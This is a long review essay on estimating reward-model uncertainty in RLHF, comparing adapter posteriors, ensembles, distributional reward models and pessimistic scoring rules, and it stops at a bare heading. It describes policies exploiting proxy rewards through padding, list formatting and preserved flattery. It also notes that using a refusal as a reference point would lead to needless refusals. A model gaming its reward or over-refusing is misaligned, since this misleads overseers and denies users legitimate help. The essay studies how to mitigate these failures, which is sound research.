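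A posterior over adapters can do better than a last-layer posterior, because changing an adapter changes the embedding. Take a network with one hidden unit, h = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and a reward of w·h, where x₁ measures how useful a response is and x₂ is 1 if it contains an invented quotation and 0 otherwise. None of the compared responses contained one, so training leaves b at 0. Suppose training sets a and w to 1. Two equally useful responses then have the same h even if only one contains an invented quotation, so a last-layer posterior gives them the same variance. A posterior that includes b adds 1 to the variance of the response with the quotation, because the comparisons never constrained b and it keeps its prior variance of 1.

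This advantage has limits. Yang and colleagues calculate the variance as

gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance of the adapter weights and g lists how much the score would change for a small change in each of them. This is the formula for a weighted sum of features again, with a much longer fixed list g in place of the embedding. The method therefore considers only small departures from one trained network. If another training run would have settled on a quite different way of judging responses, the Gaussian may give it almost no probability.

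The adapters also depend on the frozen network beneath them. No adapter can separate real quotations from invented ones if the network's activations are the same for both. Even if the activations differ, harmless novelties can widen the posterior just as the quotation did. Yang and colleagues cite some indirect evidence that the extra layers matter. In an earlier experiment on best-of-n selection, ensembles of adapters worked about as well as ensembles of whole models, while ensembles of last layers helped little.

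Another option is to make the embedding random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces each response's fixed embedding with a probability distribution and also treats the last-layer weights as uncertain. However, the random embedding represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and only the weights represent uncertainty in the model itself. A neural network still has to produce each response's distribution, and it could produce a narrow one centered on the wrong embedding.

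### Familiar, unfamiliar and selected responses

Some evidence from tests on unfamiliar inputs supports these methods. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trains the posterior over adapters together with the model instead of adding it afterwards. It had the best accuracy on five of six question-answering sets that differed from the training data. Of the four that differed most, it had the lowest calibration error on computer science, law and health, while a Laplace posterior had the lowest on engineering. When the researchers shrank the posterior variance to almost nothing, the results matched those of ordinary adapters, which suggests that the improvement came from the uncertainty. They conclude that posteriors added after training work best on familiar data and that Bayesian training is more robust to unfamiliar data.

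This is good evidence that uncertainty over adapters can carry information about new subjects. But optimisation against a reward model selects for responses that the model is wrong about, and the exam questions were not selected that way. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this problem for best-of-n, where a reward model can agree with the true reward on a language model's typical responses and still fail on the response with the highest score.

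Good calibration on ordinary data can hide this failure almost completely. Suppose that a reward model gives correct 90% error bars for most responses, but 1 response in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a very high score with narrow error bars that miss the true value. On a random test set, the error bars contain the true value 89.9% of the time, almost exactly the intended 90%. If we draw 1,000 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed response is selected whenever one appears. Even if the error bars remain correct when an unflawed response is selected, the selected response's error bars contain the true value only 33% of the time overall. With 12,500 candidates, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a flawed response would be selected almost every time.

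Better training labels would not remove this gap. Hahami and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training usually records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice, and they recommend training on the stated probabilities instead. That should improve predictions for close comparisons between familiar responses. They also say the variance is useful only if it tracks real epistemic uncertainty, but their paper is theoretical and does not test whether a last-layer posterior does so.

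*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty under one evaluation procedure and finds that the best method varies from case to case. It leaves out reinforcement learning to judge the estimates separately from the complications of training a policy, so the method that does best may not be the one that holds up under optimisation. Of the experiments here, only the one by Yang and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as selection grows stronger. A more demanding test would have people or a gold model judge the responses that score highest after heavy optimisation, then check whether the variance is higher for the bad responses than for the good ones.

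## Ensembles and reward models that predict a distribution

A Gaussian fitted around one trained network covers only small departures from that network, but an ensemble can cover larger ones. Researchers train several reward models separately and treat the disagreement between their scores as uncertainty. If five models score a response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, the training comparisons seem to determine its value. Scores of 4, −1, 2, 0 and 5 would mean that the same comparisons fit several incompatible rewards. Researchers don't have to specify any features, because the disagreement depends only on the scores.

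### When an ensemble approximates a posterior

The members of an ensemble must differ from one another. Researchers can give each one its own random starting weights, order of training examples, sample of the comparisons, or separately pretrained language model to start from.

In one simple case, this produces exact samples from the posterior. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a designer scores dirt 19 times, the noise in each score has variance 1, and each terrain weight has a prior variance of 1. Each member draws its starting weights from the prior and adds fresh noise of variance 1 to each score in its copy. Training then minimises the squared error plus a squared penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Each member's final dirt weight is the average of 20 numbers, namely its 19 noisy scores and its starting dirt weight. Across members, that average has a variance of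 20/20² = 0.05, which is the exact posterior variance. The designer never scores lava, so every member keeps its starting lava weight, and the variance of that weight stays at 1.

The ensemble members in this example disagree about lava only because their starting weights are random. If every member had started with a lava weight of 0, they would all still value lava at 0 after training. Training them on different samples of the scores would not make them disagree, because no sample contains lava.

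With language models, researchers usually start every ensemble member from the same pretrained network and randomise only the last layer. How much the members disagree far from the training data then depends on how differently they happen to extrapolate from that shared start. Some methods try to preserve the members' initial variety. *RewardUQ* describes an ensemble of small networks on top of one language model, where training penalises each network for moving away from its own random starting weights.

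Ensemble members can also appear to disagree when they predict the same preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each member can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing the preferences it predicts. If one member scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, their scores differ by 10 points but they predict the same preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

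Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 20% for 51.

### Does disagreement track error?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which video clips people should compare. Gleave and Irving (2022) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that this made better use of labels in about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks. They tried the same idea on language models. They started each ensemble member from the same pretrained model with a new random last layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries.

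In the main test, the method repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and selected one to be labeled, up to 4,096 labels in total. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement was no better than choosing at random.

The selection rule might have been at fault, so they also measured the disagreement directly. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them separate a member's errors from the randomness in the labels. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration was again little indication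 of whether the model could detect its own errors.

Gleave and Irving suggested that thousands of members might be enough, because the correlation rose with the number of members. But by the formula from Hahami and colleagues, a variance estimated from 42 members has a relative error of only 22%, compared with 100% for 3 members, so sampling noise is probably only a small part of why the correlation was still weak. Gleave and Irving's main suspicion, that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, seems more likely.

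### Ensembles under optimisation

A signal that is weak on ordinary text could still be useful if it grew stronger on the responses that optimisation finds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a design like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five proxy models on identical data, varying only the random initialisation of the last layer and the order of the examples. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

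The experiments optimised either the average score of an ensemble of five reward models or one of two cautious scores, the lowest of the five or the average minus a penalty for variance. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Of the three ensemble scores, only the average led to overoptimisation, which happened when the labels were noisy.

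In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With clean labels, disagreement almost tripled when the policy maximised the average score, so optimisation was moving towards responses the members scored differently. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times under the average score but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This is the best evidence from these early experiments that disagreement can rise where a proxy is being exploited.

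The design favoured ensembles, however. The gold model's labels defined the true reward, and the flipped labels were random, so the data contained no consistent bias that every member could learn. The proxies' errors came from limited data, random noise and small networks, and averaging reduces many such errors.

A later experiment with larger models was less encouraging. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on four public preference datasets. They used half the data for the proxies and the other half for a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. With a single proxy, the stand-in reward began to fall after about 1,500 training steps, and an ensemble of five delayed the fall only slightly. This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't overturn it, because the two experiments used different data,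 models and penalties.

### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the explanation that Gleave and Irving had proposed. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. For the third, which rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their source, they trained the reward models on a general set of text pairs labelled for whether one text follows from the other.

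The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both preference tasks and at every size. Reinforcement learning against one model lowered the agreement between models further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

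The response that one reward model scored highest also got higher scores from models from the same pretraining run than from models from other runs. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning therefore misses some of the errors they share.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared five-member ensembles of both types. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the summary selected by best-of-n sampling higher than one from the original policy. These results are for the 3-billion-parameter models.

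| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
| Average of five fine-tuning runs | 87.3% |
| Average of five pretraining runs | 90% |

For reinforcement learning, they trained a separate policy at each of several strengths of the KL penalty. Among the policies that had moved furthest from the original, the larger model's score often fell when the proxy was a single model or an ensemble of fine-tuning runs. With ensembles of pretraining runs, it fell only when the members were the smallest models. But the larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The researchers found more overoptimisation when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those data.

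The optimised policies also developed several habits that ensembling did not prevent. On the assistant task, the share of replies in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

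In the preference data, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so the ensemble members learned a real pattern and extended it too far. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so counting them would not have revealed a bias. The reward models seem to have acquired their bias toward lists from pretraining or from the way they generalised.

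The list result is also a weaker test of disagreement than it first appears, because the ensemble in this comparison used the plain average of its members' scores. Of the policies trained against a single member, those for three of the five members reached about 50% lists. The other two members may have scored lists lower, and if so, a penalty for disagreement might have had some effect. The doubling in length is harder to explain this way, because the policies trained against single members also wrote much longer summaries.

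### When every member rewards length

Suppose that each of five reward models adds one point per 100 words to the true reward, plus a small error of its own.

| | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 400 |
| True reward | 3 | 2 |
| Scores from the five members | 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 | 5.9, 6.2, 6.1, 5.8, 6.0 |
| Average score | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.16 |
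| Error of the average | 1 | 4 |

The disagreement is the same for both answers, although the error is four times as large for the padded one. Choosing by either the average score or the lowest score (5.8 against 3.8) selects the padded answer. A penalty for disagreement does not change the choice because it lowers both scores equally.

Real members would give slightly different bonuses. If the bonus per 100 words varied between members with a standard deviation of 0.05, the disagreement due to length would be 0.2 points at 400 words and 2 points at 4,000 words. Disagreement would rise visibly during training, as it did for Coste and colleagues. But the error would rise from 4 points to 40, staying at 20 times the disagreement. The penalty would have to subtract at least 20 standard deviations to stop padding from raising the score.

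Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formulas. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part c that all J members share and an independent part u of its own. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.04, a five-member ensemble has an error variance of 1.008 and an expected disagreement of 0.032. With 100 members, the error variance is still slightly above 1.

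An ensemble of J members whose errors have correlation ρ does as well as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. In this example ρ is 0.96, so five members do as well as 1.03 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of members would do only as well as two independent ones.

Optimisation makes the shared part of the errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, picking the best of K responses overstates the reward by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. Here v is the variance of the ensemble average's error, or a somewhat larger number if the errors aren't Gaussian. With 12,500 responses and the five members above, the limit is 4.4 points, compared with 0.4 if their errors had no shared part.

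No method that uses only the scores can solve this. Afrin and Shihab show that one can add any function of the response to the true reward and subtract it from every member's error without changing any score. The five members would therefore produce the same scores whether or not people value long answers. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a new human judgement, or an assumption about what people value.

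Outside evidence also has errors. If a researcher estimates the shared error by comparing the ensemble with one stronger judge, and that judge has independent noise of variance 0.5, the estimate is 1.5 instead of 1. Using two judges with independent errors removes this distortion, because their noise cancels on average when the researcher multiplies the two sets of estimated errors together. Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a language model, since two similar language models may share errors. Experiments with a gold reward model are also affected, because they rely on a single judge.

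### How far deliberate diversity helps

These ensembles may have failed only because their members were too alike. The results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this, since varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning, even though all five runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text. Members from different companies, with different architectures and data, might share even fewer errors.

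Ensembles that need less storage usually share more weights between their members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes one built on a 2-billion-parameter model. Ten separate copies would take about 90 gigabytes, while ten last layers on one frozen copy take 9.34 gigabytes and have 20,480 trainable weights in total. But because the ten layers share one embedding, they cannot differ about anything the embedding leaves out.

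The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three last layers on one shared model reached about the same gold reward as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a different comparison, in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of last layers. That agrees with the result Yang and colleagues cited to support their adapter posterior.

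Evidence from other uses of language models suggests that much of the error would remain even if the ensemble members were more varied. *Wrong Together* (2026) finds that when language models simulate human users, 58% of the variance in their errors is common to all the simulators. Disagreement among the simulators still helped to detect some errors. For estimates of differences, such as those between countries, a randomly chosen invalid estimate had an 87% chance of showing more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one. For estimates of absolute levels, the figure was 16 percentage points lower. This is probably because 65% of the shared error was constant across countries, so it cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one country's estimate from another's.

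That partly helps reward models, because choosing between two responses to a prompt also depends only on the difference between their rewards. But a bonus for length does not cancel when one response is longer than the other.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that combining several language-model judges for training, each of which grades responses against a rubric, reduces the biases peculiar to each judge but does not remove the biases they share. The paper also warns that discarding the responses on which the judges disagree most may remove examples needed for training, such as a response where only one judge correctly notices a safety problem.

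Making an ensemble more accurate can also make its members less varied. *RewardUQ* finds that model size and starting point affect the quality of uncertainty estimates more than anything else it tested, and that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. But ensemble members that start from the same tuned model all inherit any biases it has. A benchmark of ordinary comparisons would show the gain in accuracy but might not show the loss of variety, which matters most under strong optimisation.

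Pretraining the ensemble members differently also cannot correct a bias in the comparisons. If annotators favour longer responses, every well-trained member will learn to predict that preference, whatever network it started from. To make the members disagree about length, a team would have to suspect the bias and train some members on judgements from people who don't have it, or on pairs of equal length.

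### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

A different approach is to train one reward model to output a distribution. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced URM, a model with 8 billion parameters that learns from ratings of separate qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. URM outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each quality, and a weighted sum combines the qualities into a single reward.

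A reward model that predicts a mean and standard deviation can be trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts both to make the recorded ratings as probable as possible. If half of all annotators rate a type of joke 2 and the other half rate it 4, the best prediction is a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A million more ratings split the same way would leave the standard deviation at 1, because it measures disagreement between annotators. If the training data contain nothing like lava, the network still outputs some standard deviation for lava, but no rating has trained it to output a large one.

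Lou and colleagues also tried a regression method, which draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. For a rating R, the average penalty is

(μ − R)² + s²

where μ is the predicted mean and s the predicted standard deviation. This penalty is lowest when s is 0, however much annotators disagree. Some spread may remain after a short training run, but the objective gives it no connection with either disagreement or ignorance. Yet this version was the more accurate on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, where it scored 92.9% against 91.7% for maximum likelihood. The accuracy of the better version is therefore not evidence that it has learned a meaningful spread.

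Lou and colleagues measured missing knowledge by training three of these models and taking the largest gap between their rewards. This is an ensemble, with the same strengths and blind spots, but it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If all three models predict a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty comes from disagreement among annotators. If they predict means of 0, 3 and 6 with small standard deviations, the data have not settled the answer. Only the gap between models corresponds to IRD's uncertainty about lava. Lou and colleagues suggest filtering out rewards with high uncertainty of either kind, and report that this improves training. But a filter based on annotators' disagreement would remove rewards for controversial jokes and could keep rewards for unfamiliar cases like lava.

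Quantile reward models describe the distribution in more detail than a single Gaussian does. Hahami and colleagues discuss a version by Dorka (2024), which learns the distribution through quantile regression and lets the policy maximise its lower quantiles. To learn the 10% quantile, training uses a loss of 0.9 for each point the prediction is above the rating and 0.1 for each point it is below, so the prediction settles where about a tenth of ratings are lower. If 20% of people rate a response 1 and 80% rate it 5, a single Gaussian would have a mean of 4.2, which is a rating nobody gave. The quantile model would instead give 1 as the 10% quantile and 5 as the median.

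This is useful for a designer who wants to avoid responses that a minority strongly dislikes. But the spread represents variation in the ratings, so more data makes the estimated quantiles more accurate without bringing them closer together. A wide distribution is therefore not a sign that more labels would help.

The probabilistic uncertain reward model (PURM) from Sun and colleagues needs only ordinary comparisons for training. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible rewards. With no uncertainty, a reward gap of 2 points gives an 88% probability that the higher-reward response is preferred. If the gap instead has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 78%.

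A gap of 1.24 points with no spread would also give 78%, so one comparison cannot show whether the spread is wide or the gap is small. Only the pattern across many comparisons can distinguish these two cases, and an unfamiliar response has no comparisons. The training objective fits the spread to inconsistency in people's choices and does not require it to grow where evidence is missing.

Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty. When they reversed a share of the training labels, the model's uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of inconsistent labels should. They also tested it on material unlike the training data, including mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese, where its average uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat. So PURM responds somewhat to unfamiliar subjects, although its objective doesn't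 guarantee this.

But its measure of uncertainty is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, not simply the standard deviation. Overlap increases when the standard deviations grow or the means move closer together. The higher values on unfamiliar subjects could therefore be partly due to the model giving those responses similar scores.

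The measure is also weak against overoptimisation, because it would treat a response that exploits the reward model to score far above all the others as highly certain. If all the standard deviations are 1, two responses with equal means have an overlap of 1, and two whose means are 6 points apart have an overlap of 0.01. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem during reinforcement learning by comparing each response with up to 10,000 recent ones. An exploit therefore stops looking certain once the policy uses it often, though it would still get little penalty when it first appeared.

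In their reinforcement learning experiment, a penalty based on this measure delayed the fall in the stand-in reward from about 1,500 steps to about 3,000, and the reward reached a higher peak than with any other method they tried, including the five-member ensemble. That is a substantial practical gain, but the reward still fell eventually. The measured uncertainty also rose and then declined during training. The policy may have moved back towards responses that the reward model could score accurately, or it may have found errors for which the predicted distribution was narrow. Human ratings of the late responses could have distinguished these explanations. The stand-in reward model is a weaker check, because it learned from the other half of the same preference data and may share the proxy's biases.

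## Choosing actions under an uncertain reward

A posterior or an ensemble makes an agent careful only if its decision rule uses the spread, and the most obvious rule doesn't. Suppose that an agent has J equally probable candidate rewards, r₁ to r_J, and chooses the response y with the highest expected reward. That expectation is

(r₁(y) + … + r_J(y)) / J

which is itself a reward function, the average of the candidates. Two posteriors with the same average therefore lead to the same choices, even if one is narrow and the other extremely wide.

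Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected maximising the average reward for IRD because it ignores the uncertainty they had computed. In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that maximising expected utility is "the thing to do". He has a point, because if the posterior is correct, the average is the expected true reward given the evidence, and no other rule yields more true reward on average. Picking the highest-scoring response doesn't change this, because that response's expected true reward is still its average score. Coste and colleagues found that with noisy labels, the average score of an ensemble kept rising while the gold reward fell, so the ensemble can't have been a correct posterior.

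Hadfield-Menell replied that risk aversion makes up for knowledge that the posterior lacks. His team had used a Gaussian prior for convenience, although real failures can be catastrophic. Filan answered that a prior with more extreme values would not help if it were symmetric. For example, if lava has a 5% chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise worth 0, its average value is −5, so even an agent that maximises expected reward will avoid it. If lava also has a 5% chance of being worth +100, the average returns to 0 and that agent has no reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the prior would have to be asymmetric, and thought it might be easier to change the objective than to adjust the prior until the agent behaved well.

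### Why rewards need a reference point

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" because this kind of evidence doesn't determine the reward's additive constant. He took a long time to find the cause.

Suppose reward model 1 scores response A at 3 and response B at 1, while reward model 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. Adding a constant to both of model 2's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but it can change which response has the higher worst-case score.

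| Added to model 2 | Lowest score for A | Lowest score for B | Worst-case choice | Average scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −4 | B | −1, −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | B | 1.5, 1 |
| +5 | 3 | 1 | A | 4, 3.5 |

Whatever constant is added to model 2's scores, A's average score stays half a point above B's. The worst-case choice, however, switches from B to A when the constant passes 1. If the constant is large and negative, both minimum scores come from model 2 and the agent ignores model 1, while a large positive constant has the opposite effect. A variance penalty also depends on the constant. With no constant added, the two models' scores differ for A and match for B, but adding 5 makes them differ more for B than for A.

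In IRD, the likelihood did not constrain the constants, so they varied from one sampled reward to the next. They determined the minimum more often than the real differences between rewards did. The remedy is to give one outcome the same value under every candidate reward.

This reference point also determines what the agent does when it is unsure. Setting B to 0 under both models makes A worth 2 under model 1 and −1 under model 2, so the worst-case rule picks B. Setting A to 0 instead makes B worth −2 and 1, so the rule picks A. The rule picks the reference outcome unless another outcome scores higher under every candidate model. Hadfield-Menell's lesson was that a designer who wants a system to act differently when it is unsure has to specify what it should do then.

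Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in Lavaland:

- The robot's starting state. A very uncertain robot then tries to stay where it is.
- The average feature counts from the training map. An uncertain robot then looks for a route like the ones it would have taken in training.
- A measure of the total reward available on the map under each candidate. The robot then looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives whichever candidate is true.

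The training feature counts worked best. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so a familiar kind of route was usually available. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

Taking the minimum at each step, the more robust version described earlier, made an even bigger difference than taking it over the whole route. It also makes planning easier, because each cell has a fixed worst-case value and the robot can add these up as usual. Under the whole-route rule, a cell's value depends on the rest of the route, so ordinary planning methods no longer apply.

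### A reference point for a language model

A language model can't stand still as a robot can, because it has to output something. It also needs a reference point for every prompt, because the undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A refusal could serve as the reference. The model would then refuse whenever some of its candidate rewards scored an answer above a refusal and others scored it below. That might suit a dangerous request but would be a nuisance for most others.

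Researchers more often use the typical behaviour of an existing model as the baseline. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) scores a policy by how much more reward it earns than a fixed reference policy, usually one that approximates the source of the training responses. It trains the policy to raise this relative score and the reward model to lower it, while penalising the reward model for predicting the recorded preferences badly. The reward model therefore becomes pessimistic mainly where lowering the score does little harm to its fit to those preferences.

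When policies are scored relative to a reference policy, one that copies the reference scores 0 under every reward in any fixed set of candidates. The policy with the best worst-case score therefore has a worst-case score of at least 0, and if the true reward is in the set, that policy is at least as good as the reference. But staying close to the reference can also preserve its faults. If the reference model flatters users, and some candidate rewards favor flattery while others penalize it, the chosen policy will probably keep flattering them.

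The reference can also come from the responses in the training data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) starts with several policies trained directly on comparisons, each of which implies a reward. It subtracts from each implied reward that reward's average over responses to the same prompt in the data, then gives each response the lowest of the resulting scores. This is close to using the training feature counts in Lavaland. As in the step-by-step rule there, the lowest score can come from a different implied reward for each response, whereas the game between policy and reward model uses one reward for the whole policy.

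With a posterior over the reward model's last layer, using a reference point means measuring uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts an uncertainty penalty measured relative to a reference feature vector, and explains that this suits preference data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) typically sets this vector to the average features of the model's responses before reinforcement learning. A response with those average features gets no penalty, and the penalty rises fastest in directions where the earlier responses hardly varied. This gives the policy a sensible fallback, but the penalty measures how unusual a response is, which may have little to do with whether the reward model is wrong about it.

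### One formula for several scoring rules

Once the candidates share a reference point, the agent has to combine their scores into one number. Coste and colleagues compared using the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special or limiting cases of one formula.

Let p be the distribution over possible rewards for a response. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but who pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. (This β has nothing to do with the designer's skill in IRD.) The effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

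r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

Define Q* as the distribution proportional to p·exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence gives

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and its smallest value is 0, when Q = Q*. So

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so r̃ is close to the average reward. As β approaches 0, the adversary can make changes freely and r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces exactly to the variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β). For other distributions, it is an approximation.

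Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with an ensemble of ten, in which eight members rate a suspicious response highly and two don't. If the eight score it 1 and the two score it −1, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Weight the adversary puts on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
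| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.6 |

The −2.6 is lower than any member's score, so no weighting of the ten members could produce it. (Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when computing the variance, which gives 0.24 and −2.96 in the last two rows.) The approximation gets worse as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, the weight Coste and colleagues gave their small KL penalty, the exact value is −0.98 and the approximation is about −31. Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation for small ensembles because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. But the exact formula seems better when a minority of members give scores that clearly differ from the rest.

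They set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. But they acknowledge that the two do different things, since the KL weight limits how far the policy moves and β controls how pessimistic its rewards are.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether to be cautious at all. From a different starting point, which averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards, Hahami and colleagues derive the same formula with the signs reversed:

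β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

At β = 1, this gives the suspicious response 0.81, above its average of 0.6, so uncertainty makes it more attractive. That can make sense when people will judge the new responses, because a mistake then produces useful data. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method that, when new comparisons keep arriving, favours reward models that predict high rewards, but avoids such models when the data set is fixed.

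Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and their formula depends on an accurate reward distribution. If all ten ensemble members share a bias and give a bad response a score of 1, its effective reward is 1 at every β. The formula would also count differences between members' constants as disagreement, a problem they don't discuss. They suspect that the adjustable variance penalty in earlier experiments worked partly by compensating for badly calibrated ensembles. If so, fixing the penalty at 1/2β could make the results worse until calibration improves.

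### Discounting uncertain rewards

Instead of subtracting a penalty, an agent can shrink the values it is unsure about. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

with the settings used in most of the experiments. Five estimators predict how much reward the action will eventually bring; μ is their average and σ_m their standard deviation. The third quantity, σ_h, is the standard deviation of ratings from three simulated annotators. An action with an average of 10 scores 10 if all the estimates and ratings agree, and 2 if the two standard deviations add up to 4.

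The gridworlds contain a goal worth 10 and traps worth 4, and each step costs 0.1. An agent can collect the trap reward repeatedly, although the true objective penalises it. On the smallest map, with one trap, an ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times per episode late in training. Discounting rewards by both the estimators' disagreement and the annotators' disagreement reduced this to about 0. Using only the estimators' disagreement reduced it to 4, and using only the annotators' to 9. An agent that computed both but didn't discount rewards still made 13.5 visits, which supports Singha's claim that estimating uncertainty isn't enough.

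Singha wrote the rewards by hand and mentions learned reward models only as a possible extension. The five estimators differ in their estimates of an action's consequences, not of what people want. The simulated annotators also make the problem easier. One has a noise level of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement among the annotators helps indicate where the traps are.

The safe agent may also have achieved very little. Its average true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal or the trap. Its observed return of 9.1, however, would fit an agent that went almost straight to the goal. Singha reports an average gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but these figures differ by 13.1. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment shows that discounting can keep an agent away from a trap, but not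 that the agent still reaches the goal.

Singha also tested the method on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking robots. Ordinary agents reached returns of about 350 on Walker2d, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator's physics. The discounted agent stayed near 110, about the return of a separate policy trained to avoid jerky joint movements. But a similar return is weak evidence of similar walking, because an agent that was merely cautious could also earn 110.

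Dividing by uncertainty would cause another problem with a learned reward model, because it pulls every value towards 0, and the model's zero is arbitrary. When values are negative, more uncertainty raises the score. If an action has an average of −10 and its two standard deviations add up to 4, it scores −2, which beats an action that is certain to be worth −3. Singha's proof that more uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive averages.

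### Hedging at selection time

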